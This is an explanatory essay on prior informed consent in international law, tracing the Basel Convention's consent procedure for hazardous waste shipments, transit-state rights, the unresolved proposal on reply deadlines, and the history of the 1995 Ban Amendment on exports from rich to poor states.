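# Prior informed consent: the importing state's veto over hazardous waste, chemicals, modified organisms and, possibly, AI

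## Consultation without a veto, and consent with one

Prior informed consent (PIC) is a rule of international law that allows dangerous goods to be exported only after the importing country's government has received information about them and agreed to take them. The idea gained support in the 1980s, when companies in rich countries were selling pesticides abroad that their own governments had banned or restricted, and were looking for cheaper places overseas to leave toxic waste.

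Three treaties now contain the rule of prior informed consent. The Basel Convention of 22 March 1989 covers hazardous waste and requires the importing state's consent to shipments. The Rotterdam Convention of 10 September 1998 covers listed pesticides and industrial chemicals, and each state decides, chemical by chemical, whether to accept imports. The Cartagena Protocol of 29 January 2000 covers living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living organisms with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Its version of the rule, advance informed agreement (AIA), generally applies to the first import of a given organism. Dupuy and Viñuales, in *International Environmental Law* (2021), call Basel's shipment-by-shipment method a "specific" procedure and Rotterdam's a "general" one.

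The consent must come from the importing country's government, so a willing buyer is not enough. According to InforMEA's *Prior informed consent*, a glossary entry on a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, the decision belongs to the recipient country's "competent authority", the office its government has put in charge. The goods go from the state of export to the state of import, and any country they cross on the way is a state of transit. A third state is in none of these positions but may still be harmed, for instance because it lies downstream of the dump.

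Dupuy and Viñuales point out that "prior informed consent" also refers to the consent of indigenous peoples, for example before a government moves them off their land. A separate body of law, with its own treaties, governs that consent.

### Warning the neighbours

Consent is the stricter of two duties that a state may owe before it exposes another to danger. The milder duty, consultation without a veto, is to warn the other state and consult it, but the state where the activity takes place still makes the decision. The fullest written statement of this milder duty comes from the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that codifies and develops international law for the United Nations General Assembly, in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

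The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's rapporteur for the project, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them. They still carry some weight. A United Nations compilation of court decisions that refer to them begins with a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when they were still a draft. Their central duty also has support in custom, the unwritten law that binds states without a treaty. Dupuy and Viñuales treat notification and consultation as the minimum that cooperation between states requires, and Tignino, in *Prior Notification and Water Rights*, finds that states generally accept a duty to notify others on the same river of works that may significantly harm them.

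A company's plan to build a chemical plant on a river just upstream of a border could fall under the articles, which apply to lawful activities that risk causing "significant transboundary harm" through their physical consequences. Significant means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. The test combines the probability of harm with its size, so the plant would qualify whether it was very likely to foul the neighbour's water or had a small chance of causing a disaster. The Commission included only physical consequences to keep the subject manageable, which left out the harm that one state's monetary or economic policy may do to another.

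The state where the plant would stand, which the articles call the state of origin, must require the company to get a permit, and must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm across the border. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin sends the neighbour the assessment and the technical information behind it. It then waits up to six months for a reply before deciding.

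Either government may call for consultations under Article 9. They agree on a reasonable time frame and look for protective measures that strike "an equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists unranked factors for them to weigh, including the degree of risk, the plant's importance to the state of origin, whether the company could build elsewhere or make its product by other means, and how far each side will help pay for prevention.

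If the talks fail, the state of origin may authorise the plant anyway. Article 9 obliges it to take the neighbour's interests into account and leaves the neighbour's legal rights intact. The Commission explained in its commentary that if the state of origin could not go ahead, the neighbour would in effect hold a veto over a lawful project on another state's territory. The classic precedent is the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* of 1957, in which the tribunal refused to require Spain's agreement for French works on a Pyrenean lake.

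The neighbour can often delay a project but cannot stop it. A state that has received no notice, and has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, can demand the procedure. If consultations follow, it can ask the state of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The International Court of Justice went further in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on their shared river. As Dupuy and Viñuales report, the Court held that a state may not authorise or carry out the works while the agreed procedure for cooperation is still running. The state of origin may withhold information vital to its national security or industrial secrets. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, or agree on a way to settle it, within six months, either can insist on a fact-finding commission, whose report both must consider in good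 faith. A government that takes proper precautions, listens with an open mind and then approves the plant has probably broken no rule in the articles, however strongly the neighbour objected.

### A drum of the plant's waste

Suppose the plant is now running, and the company wants to send a drum of its waste to a landfill across the border. Mehri (1988), in *Prior Informed Consent*, describes how the United States handled such a drum under a 1984 law, before any of the three treaties existed. The company told the Environmental Protection Agency what the waste was, how much there was, where it would enter the foreign country and how someone there would treat or bury it. The State Department passed this on to the foreign government, with a description of the American rules for the same waste, and asked it to consent or object in writing. The drum could not leave without written consent unless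 the two countries already had an agreement covering such shipments.

This procedure has no equivalent to Article 10. The foreign government can refuse without having to weigh its own risk against the company's savings or look for a compromise.

Whether the neighbour has a veto depends on whose territory the hazard will be in, not on how dangerous it is. An explosion at the plant could do the neighbour far more damage than one drum in a landfill, yet the neighbour has no veto over the plant. If the company buries the drum on its own side of the border, a hundred metres from the river, the neighbour is again entitled to consultation at most, even if the waste will sooner or later reach its water.

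On this view, a veto over transfers restricts states much less than a veto over projects. A government already controls its own border and can refuse waste there, subject to its trade agreements. The exporting state gives up no control over its own territory by accepting this. It can store the waste, treat it, or offer it to another country, whereas a veto over the plant itself would end the project. The contrast is imperfect because a plant with nowhere to send its waste may have to close. Even then, the refusal places no legal limit on what the exporting state may build at home.

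The importing state already had the right to refuse. A consent rule adds a duty on the exporting state to respect the refusal and help enforce it by stopping the goods before they leave. Langlet's *Prior informed consent and hazardous trade*, a Stockholm law dissertation, identifies three aims in the regulation of this trade, which are to protect health and the environment, to avoid obstructing trade, and to strengthen the ability of states, especially importing states, to control what crosses their borders. Langlet notes that these aims can conflict. A legal right to refuse is little use to a government that doesn't know a shipment is coming. Mehri adds that many poor countries had no means of policing their borders against unwanted imports, and that the staff of an agriculture ministry might be one or two people with "nothing but a motorcycle and no fuel".

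### Why notice was not enough

Several exporting states dealt with that difficulty by sending information and leaving the rest to the importer. Mehri places the policies of the time on a range from an outright export ban to "let the buyer beware." Consent falls between the ban and the various systems of notice.

The notice systems worked poorly. American notices about chemicals and pesticides went to the importing country's embassy in Washington and often reached the responsible officials long after the pesticides had arrived, if at all. Under an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (a group of mostly rich market economies) scheme, the exporting state gave notice only before the first shipment of a chemical. A government might let a small shipment in without knowing that others would follow for years.

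If an importing state does not answer a notification, the goods can enter under a system that requires only notice, but not under one that requires written consent. This is probably the best argument for requiring consent in countries with weak administrations, and it holds even if their officials lack expertise in toxicology.

Importing states still have to decide at some point, and the critics have a point about how well they can do so. Malaysia's Pesticides Board had existed for nine years without carrying out a single study, and its chairman admitted that it lacked the expertise and equipment to examine the effects of toxic pesticides. Such a board can sign a consent form with no more understanding of the risks than it has when it files a notice. The American pesticide industry's trade association had a different objection, calling the approach "inherently impractical, burdensome, and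 bureaucratic". Mehri, who favoured consent, conceded that it would not solve every problem.

In June 1986, exporters in the Netherlands began to follow a voluntary consent procedure for certain banned or restricted chemicals. Shell's Dutch company used it eight times in the first year for the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. One country replied that it would stop importing such insecticides because it feared richer countries would reject crops carrying their residues, and Shell ended its exports there. Another allowed one aldrin product for named uses for a few months. This early evidence covers very few cases, but it shows governments making decisions because they were asked to.

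The right to prior informed consent (PIC) still comes only from treaties and national laws. Dupuy and Viñuales consider it premature to call PIC part of customary law, though they see no reason in principle why it could not become so. General international law therefore entitles a state outside the treaties to notification and consultation from its neighbours, but does not require exporters to wait for its consent.

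### What a consent rule has to settle

A rule requiring an importer's consent must also specify what triggers the duty, who notifies, who decides and by what deadline, how to treat silence, whether a refusal needs reasons, and what happens after a breach. The 1980s schemes that Mehri surveys had already handled several of these questions in different ways.

The usual trigger for chemicals was a ban or severe restriction in the exporting country. This lets the scheme use a judgment that a competent regulator has already made, but it can come too late. American firms shipped several hundred thousand dangerous baby pacifiers abroad between June 1977, when their government announced a ban, and February 1978, when the ban took effect. A scheme that counted only formal bans could also have missed leptophos, a pesticide that attacks the nerves, which went from the United States to 50 countries between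 1971 and 1976 without ever being registered for American use. The alternative is a shared list or definition, which the parties have to negotiate and keep up to date.

The notice may come from the company or from its government. The American waste law used both, which meant that a public authority backed the information. Where the notice is sent also matters, as the letters to embassies showed, so several schemes had each state name one office to receive notices.

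The importing state need not be the only one with a say. Guidelines that experts drafted for the United Nations Environment Programme in 1985 would have had the exporting state block a waste shipment if it was not satisfied that the site abroad could handle the waste soundly, even if the importing state had consented. This guards against a government that agrees out of ignorance or for money. But it also lets the exporting state overrule the importing state's judgment about its own territory, which fits poorly with a rule based on respect for that judgment.

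A deadline has little force until the drafters say what happens when it passes. A 1986 European Commission proposal would have let a chemical export proceed if the importing country had not replied within 60 days. Environmental groups objected that treating silence as agreement, known as tacit consent, brought back a presumption in favour of exporting. They were right about the effect, since tacit consent gives up the main advantage of consent over notice. The 1985 guidelines required explicit agreement from the state of import but accepted silence as consent from a state of transit.

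The two duties also differ in whether states must give reasons. Under the 2001 articles, a state that demands to be notified must give a documented explanation of its fears, and a state that rejects the demand must give one for its refusal. Under the American waste law, the foreign government had only to consent or object. A right to refuse without explanation helps a ministry that has no toxicologists, but a government could also use it to protect a domestic producer from competition.

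*Key provisions of the Basel Convention*, a factsheet from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, explains that when waste is shipped illegally, the Convention makes one or more of the states involved responsible for ensuring its safe disposal, by taking it back or otherwise. Return is a sensible remedy for a sealed drum of waste, but it is much less useful once farmers have sprayed a pesticide or a modified organism has begun to breed.

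## The Basel Convention of 1989 and its consent procedure

By the late 1980s, a company in a rich country could save a lot of money by sending its hazardous waste abroad. Krueger (1996), in *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, puts disposal costs at $100 to $2,000 a ton in industrialised countries and $2.50 to $50 a ton in Africa. Stricter rules explain part of the gap. According to Hackett (1990), in *An Assessment of the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements*, an American law of 1984 banned putting hazardous waste in the ground unless the Environmental Protection Agency had determined that nothing hazardous would escape. Many disposal sites closed, and local residents fought proposals for new ones.

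Between 80 and 90 per cent of the hazardous waste that crossed a border went from one industrialised country to another, often to a plant with better equipment or more room. The scandals came from the remaining 10 to 20 per cent. The ship Khian Sea carried incinerator ash from Philadelphia around the world for several years while one government after another turned it away, and some of the ash ended up in Haiti. The consent rule that Mehri describes never applied to the ash because American law did not class it as hazardous.

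In Koko, Nigeria, about 8,000 mislabelled barrels of Italian waste leaked. Italy agreed to take the waste back after other countries refused to let the ship carrying it, the Karin B, unload. Nigeria threatened dumpers with the death penalty. In 1988 the Organization of African Unity condemned the dumping of hazardous waste in Africa, and Guinea-Bissau, under pressure from its neighbours, gave up a lucrative contract to import it. A duty to obtain consent would not by itself have prevented either episode. The rules would also have had to cover municipal ash and deal with exporters who lied about what was in the barrels.

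Rich countries already had rules for the trade among themselves. Forty-one missing drums of soil, contaminated with dioxin by an explosion at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, turned up in a barn in northern France in 1983. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Community both responded in 1984 by requiring notice before hazardous waste crossed a border, and both moved towards consent in 1986. But according to Krueger, only three countries had put the 1986 European directive into national law within two years. In June 1987, the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) approved the Cairo Guidelines, which had been drafted in 1985. The guidelines extended the idea of consent to the whole world but were not binding, and the council called for a treaty at the same meeting.

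### Ban, notice or consent

Talks began in October 1987. Industrialised states wanted the exporting state to be able to ship waste once it had given notice. Developing countries, with African governments prominent among them, wanted to end the trade altogether, and had the support of Greenpeace and other campaigners.

A ban had practical as well as moral attractions. Officials would have had to stop every load of listed waste, but nobody would have had to judge each load's risk. A consent rule requires someone to assess every proposal and follow the waste to its final disposal. For developing countries, this "borders on the unrealistic", in the words of Katharina Kummer, quoted by Krueger.

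The proposed ban would also have stopped the much larger trade between rich countries, including recyclable waste that the OECD valued at $16 billion in 1989. UNEP opposed the ban because a foreign plant is sometimes the safest place to treat a particular waste. Other critics expected a ban to drive the trade underground, or objected that it would deny governments the right to accept waste. These objections are reasonable against a ban on all shipments, but weaker against a ban on shipments from rich states to poor ones, which the parties adopted in 1995 and which is now Article 4A of the treaty.

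In Krueger's account, such practical considerations played only a minor part in the outcome. Industrialised states could reject any new rules and leave the trade as it was, but after Koko they were under political pressure to accept something, and their own organisations had already endorsed consent. The final conference lasted three days in March 1989, and the opposing camps needed informal talks, convened by UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, to reach a text they could accept.

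No African state signed the convention on the first day, when 35 other states and the European Community did, according to the United Nations' official record of signatures and ratifications, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. Nigeria signed a year later and was the only African state ever to sign, though most others later joined by accession. West Germany, Britain and the United States also delayed, for the opposite reason. Observers have disagreed about whether the developing countries won or lost at Basel. The reluctance on both sides fits Krueger's view that consent was a compromise. African states then wrote the Bamako Convention of 1991, which banned imports of hazardous waste into the continent.

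### Countries along the route

By December 1988, a separate dispute over the rights of transit states was holding up the talks. Developing countries insisted that no hazardous waste should cross their territory without their consent. American law entitled transit states only to notice, and the Cairo Guidelines treated their silence as consent. A transit state bears the risk of a spill and may earn little from the cargo, so it had a serious claim to a veto. Exporters faced the prospect that any government along the route could block a shipment the importing state wanted.

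Article 6 settles the dispute by letting each transit state choose whether to require its written consent. A transit state that is a party to the Convention must promptly acknowledge the notification. It then has 60 days to consent, with or without conditions, to refuse, or to ask for more information. Normally the waste may not set out until the transit state has consented in writing, so a shipment cannot start if that state does not reply. But a party may announce in advance that it does not require written consent for transit, either generally or under specific conditions. If such a state does not reply within 60 days, the state of export may let the waste go through.

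Article 4 of the Convention preserves both the rights of coastal states in their waters and the navigational rights of ships, but it does not settle which prevails when a ship carrying waste passes offshore. When Colombia joined, it declared that nobody could interpret the Convention as preventing it from applying its own rules in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls the resources.

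### A load of batteries

Suppose a company in country A wants to send used lead-acid batteries through country B to a recycler in country C, and all three countries are parties. Under the current treaty text, in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, waste is hazardous if it belongs to a listed category and has at least one listed dangerous property, such as being toxic. It is also hazardous if the law of A, B or C defines it as hazardous. If only C's law did so, C's government or the importer would have to give notice of the shipment, rather than A's government or the exporter.

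The consent procedure also covers "other wastes" on a separate list, including the ash from burning household waste (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)43*, EU Monitor, 2025). A cargo like the Khian Sea's would therefore now need consent.

Before anyone asks importing state C for its consent, exporting state A has to decide whether the convention permits it to export the waste batteries. Article 4 forbids the export if C has told the other parties that it bans such imports. Otherwise, A may allow the export if A can't dispose of the batteries in an environmentally sound way itself, or if recyclers in C need them as raw material. The parties to the convention can also agree on other grounds for allowing exports.

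A must also refuse if it has reason to believe that the recycler will not manage the batteries in an environmentally sound way, which means taking all practicable steps to protect health and the environment. This duty applies even if C is willing to take the batteries, and A cannot transfer its responsibility to C. American law had demanded much less. Hackett points out that the Environmental Protection Agency checked whether the foreign government had consented but did not assess whether the foreign plant could treat the waste. The agency's inspector general described the programme in 1988 as in "shambles".

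The exporting state's duty is hard to apply. Krueger reports criticism that the treaty does not make clear whether the exporting or the importing country sets the standard for sound management. If A applies its own standard, it can overrule C's regulators, as the Cairo Guidelines would also have allowed. If A accepts C's standard, the duty adds little to C's consent. The duty is most useful when A has specific evidence of a problem, such as a report that the recycler pours acid into a ditch, because A then cannot use C's consent to justify the export.

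If A sees no reason to refuse, the procedure continues as follows.

1. A's competent authority notifies the competent authorities of B and C in writing, or makes the exporter do so through it. The notice must be in a language that C accepts. Annex V A of the Convention prescribes its contents, which include the reason for the export, the nature of the waste and the method of disposal. The notice must also state clearly how the movement would affect health and the environment.

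2. C replies in writing. It may consent, with or without conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. Article 6 does not require C to justify a refusal, although the standard form, in a copy from the Government of Botswana (2020), has a space for "reasons for objecting". If C doubts that the recycler is up to the job, it can ask the Convention's secretariat for the names of consultants who could check, but the secretariat will not pay for their work.

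3. C also confirms that the exporter and the recycler have a contract that specifies environmentally sound management. A may not let the batteries leave until it has written confirmation that the notifier has received both this and C's consent. It needs B's consent as well, unless B has waived the requirement. B and C may insist on insurance, a bond or another guarantee.

4. A movement document travels with the batteries from the start of the journey to the point of disposal, and each person who takes charge of them signs it.

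5. The recycler tells the exporter and A's authority when the batteries arrive, and again when it has finished with them. The form used in Britain, the *Movement document for transboundary movements and shipments of waste*, has a box for certifying that disposal or recovery is complete. If A receives no such news, its authority or the exporter must alert C.

For regular shipments, the governments involved can agree to a single notification covering up to 12 months. The waste must have the same physical and chemical characteristics each time, go to the same recycler and pass through the same customs offices. The importing state can make its consent conditional on being told the exact quantities or receiving periodic lists of the waste to be shipped.

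The final report that disposal is complete is important because batteries delivered to a recycler's yard are still hazardous waste. Article 6 requires this report only "in due course", which is a weakness because an exporter who hears nothing for months may not know whether the recycler is slow or has dumped the load.

### Sending the waste back

Suppose C consents but the recycler goes bankrupt before it can process the batteries. Article 8 gives the states concerned 90 days from when C informs A and the secretariat to arrange another sound means of disposal, unless they agree on a different period. If they find none, A must ensure that the exporter takes the batteries back, and B may not obstruct their return.

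Under Article 9, illegal traffic includes moving waste without the required notice or consent, obtaining consent by fraud, shipping a load that differs materially from its documents, and deliberately dumping waste in breach of the Convention. If the exporter or producer is at fault, A must ensure within 30 days that they take the waste back, or take it back itself if necessary. If return is impracticable, A must ensure proper disposal in some other way. If the importer or recycler is at fault, C has 30 days to ensure sound disposal. If nobody can assign blame, the governments must cooperate to deal with the waste as soon as possible.

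Under these rules, Italy would have had to remove the Koko barrels from Nigeria if the exporter had falsified the markings. In other cases the exporter and the importer may blame each other while the waste sits in port. The parties declare illegal traffic criminal and must pass laws to punish it, but enforcement depends on their own police and courts. In 1990, Hackett doubted that any international body had shown it could enforce an environmental agreement.

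### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The Convention has 191 parties. The United States signed it in March 1990 but has never ratified it. The only other signatory that has not ratified it is Haiti, where some of the Philadelphia ash was left.

Article 4 forbids parties to export waste covered by the Convention to non-parties or import it from them. The United States is not a party, so the ban does not bind it, but buyers in countries that are parties still cannot lawfully import such waste from American companies. The ban keeps waste away from places where the Convention's safeguards do not apply, and it gives non-parties a reason to join. The rules on transit are more lenient. If B were a non-party, A would have to notify it but would not need its consent under the Convention.

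Article 11 lets a party trade with a non-party, despite the general bar, under a separate agreement whose provisions are no less environmentally sound than Basel's. An agreement made before the Convention took effect for that party can continue if it is compatible with environmentally sound management.

This exception matters for American waste because the United States had made agreements with Canada and Mexico in 1986, and American officials estimated that about 85 per cent of the country's hazardous waste exports went to Canada. Hackett explains that exporters under such agreements still had to give written notice, but the agreement itself supplied the foreign government's consent. Greenpeace objected to allowing deals outside the Convention. On paper, Article 11 protects the standard of waste treatment, but it does not expressly require that the importing government be asked about each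 shipment, so two countries can satisfy it with a looser form of consent than Article 6 requires.

### If C never replies

In the battery example, if B has agreed but C has not answered, A must keep the load at home. Article 6 states that C "shall respond" but sets no deadline, and no other body can consent on C's behalf. The exporter can store the batteries and send reminders, or look for a recycler elsewhere and start again. If it ships them anyway, it commits illegal traffic. If C eventually agrees, B's consent may have expired by then, because the standard form lets a government put an end date on its consent.

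The rule protects an understaffed ministry, but it can hurt countries that need to export their waste. The Maldives told a meeting in June 2026 that many small island states rely on sending hazardous waste abroad for disposal. Their waste stays where it is if the country that could treat it does not reply.

Russia has proposed a deadline for importing states to answer. According to the Basel Convention secretariat's page *Proposal to amend paragraph 2 of Article 6*, the parties received the proposal in January 2021 and put off a decision at their conferences in 2022 and 2023. Russia originally proposed 30 days and changed this to 90 in October 2024.

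The parties discussed the revised proposal in Geneva on 4 May 2025. Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, the Arab Group and others supported it, according to the *Daily report for 4 May 2025* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for environmental talks. Zambia also welcomed it, but both Zambia and India insisted that silence must not count as consent. The European Union, Britain, Japan and several others opposed it. EU countries already had to answer within 30 days under their own rules, and the Commission saw little gain in a slow amendment that would need 144 ratifications by its count and would bind only the states that ratified it.

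The opponents had a point that the amendment would do little. It set a time limit for replies but did not treat silence as consent. If C had not replied after 90 days, it would be in breach of its duty, but the batteries still could not leave A. The breach might embarrass a government into answering, but it would not help one that lacks the staff to assess the request. Only tacit consent would let the shipment go ahead without a reply, and Zambia and India had spoken against that.

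The conference deferred the proposal on 5 May (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). It separately asked for a report on other ways to improve the procedure. When a working group discussed a draft in June 2026, African states asked for clarity on what counts as a failure to respond and for guidance on tacit consent (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–26 June 2026*, 2026). The group sent the draft back for revision before the next conference, due in Panama in April 2027. Until the parties agree on a change, C can leave the letter unanswered indefinitely.

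## The ban on waste exports from rich to poor states, 1989–2019

The Basel procedure protects people much less when their government consents to a shipment. They must then rely on the exporting state to stop waste bound for unsound treatment, but that state may know little about the treatment site and usually wants to get rid of the waste. Many developing countries therefore wanted a ban on exports from rich states to poor ones, even when the importing government had agreed.

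An offer to Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa, shows why waste exports caused concern. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an American newsletter, the country signed a five-year contract with two British companies to take 15 million tons of tanning and pharmaceutical waste for $600 million, or $40 a ton. The newsletter dates the signing to February 1989, but *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism?*, a Georgetown University case study by Montgomery, places the deal in 1988, which fits other accounts better.

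Disposing of that much waste at home would have cost at least $1.5 billion at the prices Krueger gives for industrialised countries. The money mattered even more to Guinea-Bissau. In October 1989 its creditors agreed to relief on $21 million of its debt, according to a notice from the Paris Club, a group of lending governments (*Guinea-Bissau*, 1989). The contract would have brought in almost six times as much every year.

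The government gave up the contract because of political pressure, especially from abroad, not because it had found that the risks outweighed the income. In Montgomery's view, the government was trying to balance its economic and environmental goals until outsiders stopped it. Opponents of the trade could reply that a consent rule would have let the deal through.

### Why a government's consent might not be enough

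One objection to relying on consent is that a government desperate for money is hardly free to refuse. El Temps (1990), a Catalan magazine, reported that waste companies' offers often exceeded the receiving country's gross domestic product. Sohm (2022), in *‘Big Clean’, the ‘Death Ship’ and the Hazardous Waste Trade*, a history of two scandals involving West Germany and Turkey, finds that dealers and policy makers misleadingly presented waste exports as a substitute for borrowing and a route to development.

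A poor state's need for money is, by itself, a weak reason to disregard its consent. Poor states also sell timber and fishing rights for this reason, and few people would call all those sales invalid. The objection is stronger for waste because the waste remains after the payments end. Guinea-Bissau would have received income for five years and then had 15 million tons of waste to look after.

A separate objection is that the authority may be unable to judge the risk, as the chairman of Malaysia's Pesticides Board admitted about pesticides. In 1996, Krueger called the validity of developing countries' consent "uncertain" because they lacked administrative and financial resources. Atteh's study of dumping in West Africa, *The Political Economy of Environmental Degradation*, traces weak regulation there to underdevelopment and dependence on foreign powers. If Atteh is right, a few training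 courses will not be enough to strengthen regulation.

Even a well-informed government that does not need the money may consent to a danger that falls on someone else. In 1988 Benin signed a contract to store as much as 50 million tons of toxic waste over ten years, according to Mandala Projects, an online collection of case studies. The same account cites a report in *Africa Analysis*, a London publication, that Benin had chosen the Abomey region for foreign waste because it was the centre of opposition to the regime. That claim rests on one press report, about a cargo said to be nuclear waste, which the Basel Convention would not cover. But the problem is real, because Article 6 requires the consent of a government and not of the people who will live beside the dump. Rich countries also put dumps where residents object, though those residents can more often sue or vote the government out.

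### From the African walkout to the 1995 amendment

The African delegations pressed for a ban at Basel in 1989. The Basel Action Network, an American group that campaigns against the toxic waste trade, says in *Country Status* (2026), a table with notes, that the United States and some other developed countries blocked one version of the ban after another. The African group then walked out, promising to write its own convention.

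Developing countries first pursued the ban in other forums. Krueger recounts that, soon after Basel, the European Community agreed under the Lomé IV Convention, a trade and aid agreement, to stop exporting hazardous waste to the African, Caribbean and Pacific states party to it. The Bamako Convention of January 1991 instead required its African parties to ban imports. Its ban also covers radioactive waste and products that a government has banned or withdrawn for health or environmental reasons. Waste can still move between African states with prior informed consent.

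The Lomé ban relied on European officials to stop waste before it left, whereas Bamako relied on African customs services, whose weakness was part of the problem. Krueger doubted that states would implement Bamako successfully but thought it had built momentum for a wider ban. Bamako took effect only in April 1998. The Basel Action Network lists 28 parties to it, and Guinea-Bissau is not among them. Central American states agreed an import ban in 1992, and Pacific island states did so in 1995.

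At the first conference of the parties to the Basel Convention, held in Uruguay in 1992, developing countries asked for a total ban on waste exports from rich states. According to SPREP's factsheet *Basel Convention*, the conference instead asked industrialised countries to prohibit exports to developing countries for final disposal, and said that waste sent for recycling should receive environmentally sound treatment.

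The parties went further on 25 March 1994. Under *Decision II/12* (InforMEA), OECD members were to stop sending hazardous waste to non-members for final disposal at once, and to end exports for recycling by 31 December 1997. *The Basel Ban* (Puckett, 1997) credits China and the G-77, the developing countries' negotiating group, with leading the push for the decision. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had signalled days earlier that they would not accept it, and Australia, Japan and Canada held out longest, but all of them eventually joined the consensus.

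*Banning Waste Exports* (Montgomery 1994) attributes the reluctant states' change of position to the legal form of the ban. The ban was a decision of the conference, which was closer to a resolution than to a treaty obligation, so these states gave up little by accepting it. Malaysia and Brazil, however, regarded the decision as binding. Supporters proposed an amendment to the treaty itself to settle whether the ban was binding.

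The parties adopted the amendment by consensus on 22 September 1995, as decision III/1, but the Basel Convention Secretariat's *Decisions and Report Adopted by the Third Meeting* (1995) records doubts from several of them. Russia declared that it did not consider itself bound, because the final wording was much broader than the draft and delegates had had little time to study it. Canada accepted the case for a ban on exports for final disposal, but would not consider ratifying until a technical group had worked out which recyclable materials the amendment covered. Australia called the result "a half-measure" that did nothing about developing countries' own waste or their capacity to treat it.

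### What Article 4A forbids

The Ban Amendment added Article 4A and Annex VII to the Convention. The annex, as printed in the UK government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements* (2024), is one line: "Parties and other States which are members of OECD, EC, Liechtenstein." The European Union has since replaced the European Community (EC).

The first paragraph of Article 4A requires every party listed in Annex VII to prohibit exports of hazardous waste for final disposal, such as landfill or incineration, to any state outside the annex. The second does the same for recovery, which includes recycling metals and burning waste as fuel. However, the ban on exports for recovery covers only waste that is hazardous under the Convention's own lists, not waste that is hazardous solely because a party's national law defines it so. Costa Rica reserved its position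 in 1995 over this exclusion.

If a German company wants to send used lead-acid batteries to a recycler in Guinea-Bissau, Germany must forbid the export even if Guinea-Bissau has agreed in writing, because Germany is in Annex VII and has accepted the amendment. The ban applies even though Guinea-Bissau has not ratified the amendment, because Article 4A covers exports to all states outside the annex. The Basel Convention secretariat's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms that the amendment does not expressly create rights or duties for importing states. If the company were Japanese, the ordinary consent procedure would apply, since Japan has not accepted the amendment.

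The ban leaves much of the hazardous waste trade under the consent procedure. Waste may still move between rich states, between poor states, and from poor states to rich ones. Malaysia's environment minister wanted to keep that last route open in 1994 because OECD countries had the plants to treat the waste.

Article 4A applies to hazardous waste but not to the Convention's "other wastes", which include household waste, the ash from burning it, and many mixed plastics. The ban would therefore stop a cargo like the Khian Sea's only if the ash met the definition of hazardous waste.

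Some waste falls outside the treaty. Greenpeace told the 1995 conference that uncontaminated scrap metal did. National definitions can leave larger gaps. When Suriname learned in 1994 of two plans to send it American municipal waste and sludge, the American government sympathised but said it had no legal power to stop exports of waste that American law did not class as hazardous.

States have also disagreed about whether the amendment limits separate agreements under Article 11. Australia maintained in 1995 that it could still make them. Article 11 opens by lifting only the bar on trade with non-parties, which suggests that Article 4A still applies, but it also provides that the Convention "shall not affect" shipments under certain agreements compatible with sound management. It is therefore unclear whether a rich state could rely on this provision to send waste to a poor one.

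### Counting to three quarters

The amendment did not take effect for another 24 years, partly because the parties could not agree on how many ratifications it needed. Article 17 requires acceptance by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them", which does not make clear which parties to count. It could mean three quarters of the states that were parties when the conference adopted the amendment, or three quarters of the current parties, in which case the number needed would rise as new states joined the Convention.

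Indonesia and Switzerland brokered a solution, and in 2011 the parties adopted the fixed count. Their decision, in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, adds that this interpretation does not oblige any party to ratify. The Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* put the number of parties in September 1995 at 87, so 66 of them had to ratify. States that joined the Convention later could also ratify, but their ratifications did not count towards the 66.

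The amendment was still two ratifications short at the time of the 2019 conference, according to InforMEA's text of the decision. Saint Kitts and Nevis ratified on 29 August, and Croatia supplied the last ratification needed on 6 September (Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* reported 97 ratifications in all). The ban took effect ninety days later, on 5 December 2019. By then most Annex VII states had already ratified the amendment or written the ban into national law, so its entry into force changed less for them than the long wait suggests.

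The amendment now has 104 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle sur le contrôle des mouvements transfrontières*. The rejected reading would require 144, so the ban would still not be in force.

Among the states in Annex VII, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have not ratified the amendment, and the United States has not joined the Convention. These absences matter most, because the amendment prohibits exports only from states in the annex. Russia, India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and the Philippines have not ratified it either. Mexico ratified it in 2022, and Brazil and Thailand in 2023.

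### Arguments over the ban

Montgomery argued in detail against the ban just after the 1994 decision, objecting mainly that it would turn rich states into "environmental nannies" who decided what was good for poor ones. Montgomery thought each state should weigh the income against the risk for itself, even though some would choose badly.

Developing countries had asked for the ban and rich ones had resisted it, which weakens this complaint. A government may reasonably want a rule that protects it from offers it would find hard to refuse. But a collective request does not answer the complaint for every state. Guinea-Bissau joined the Convention only in 2005 and has never accepted the amendment, yet it cannot import hazardous waste from Germany even if it builds an excellent plant to handle it.

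Montgomery also argued that OECD membership was a poor guide to which states could handle waste. Hong Kong, outside the OECD, had a modern treatment plant running below capacity, while Greenpeace itself had criticised Spain, a member, for its handling of imported waste. Mexico was about to join, but an OECD official said membership would not improve its environmental rules.

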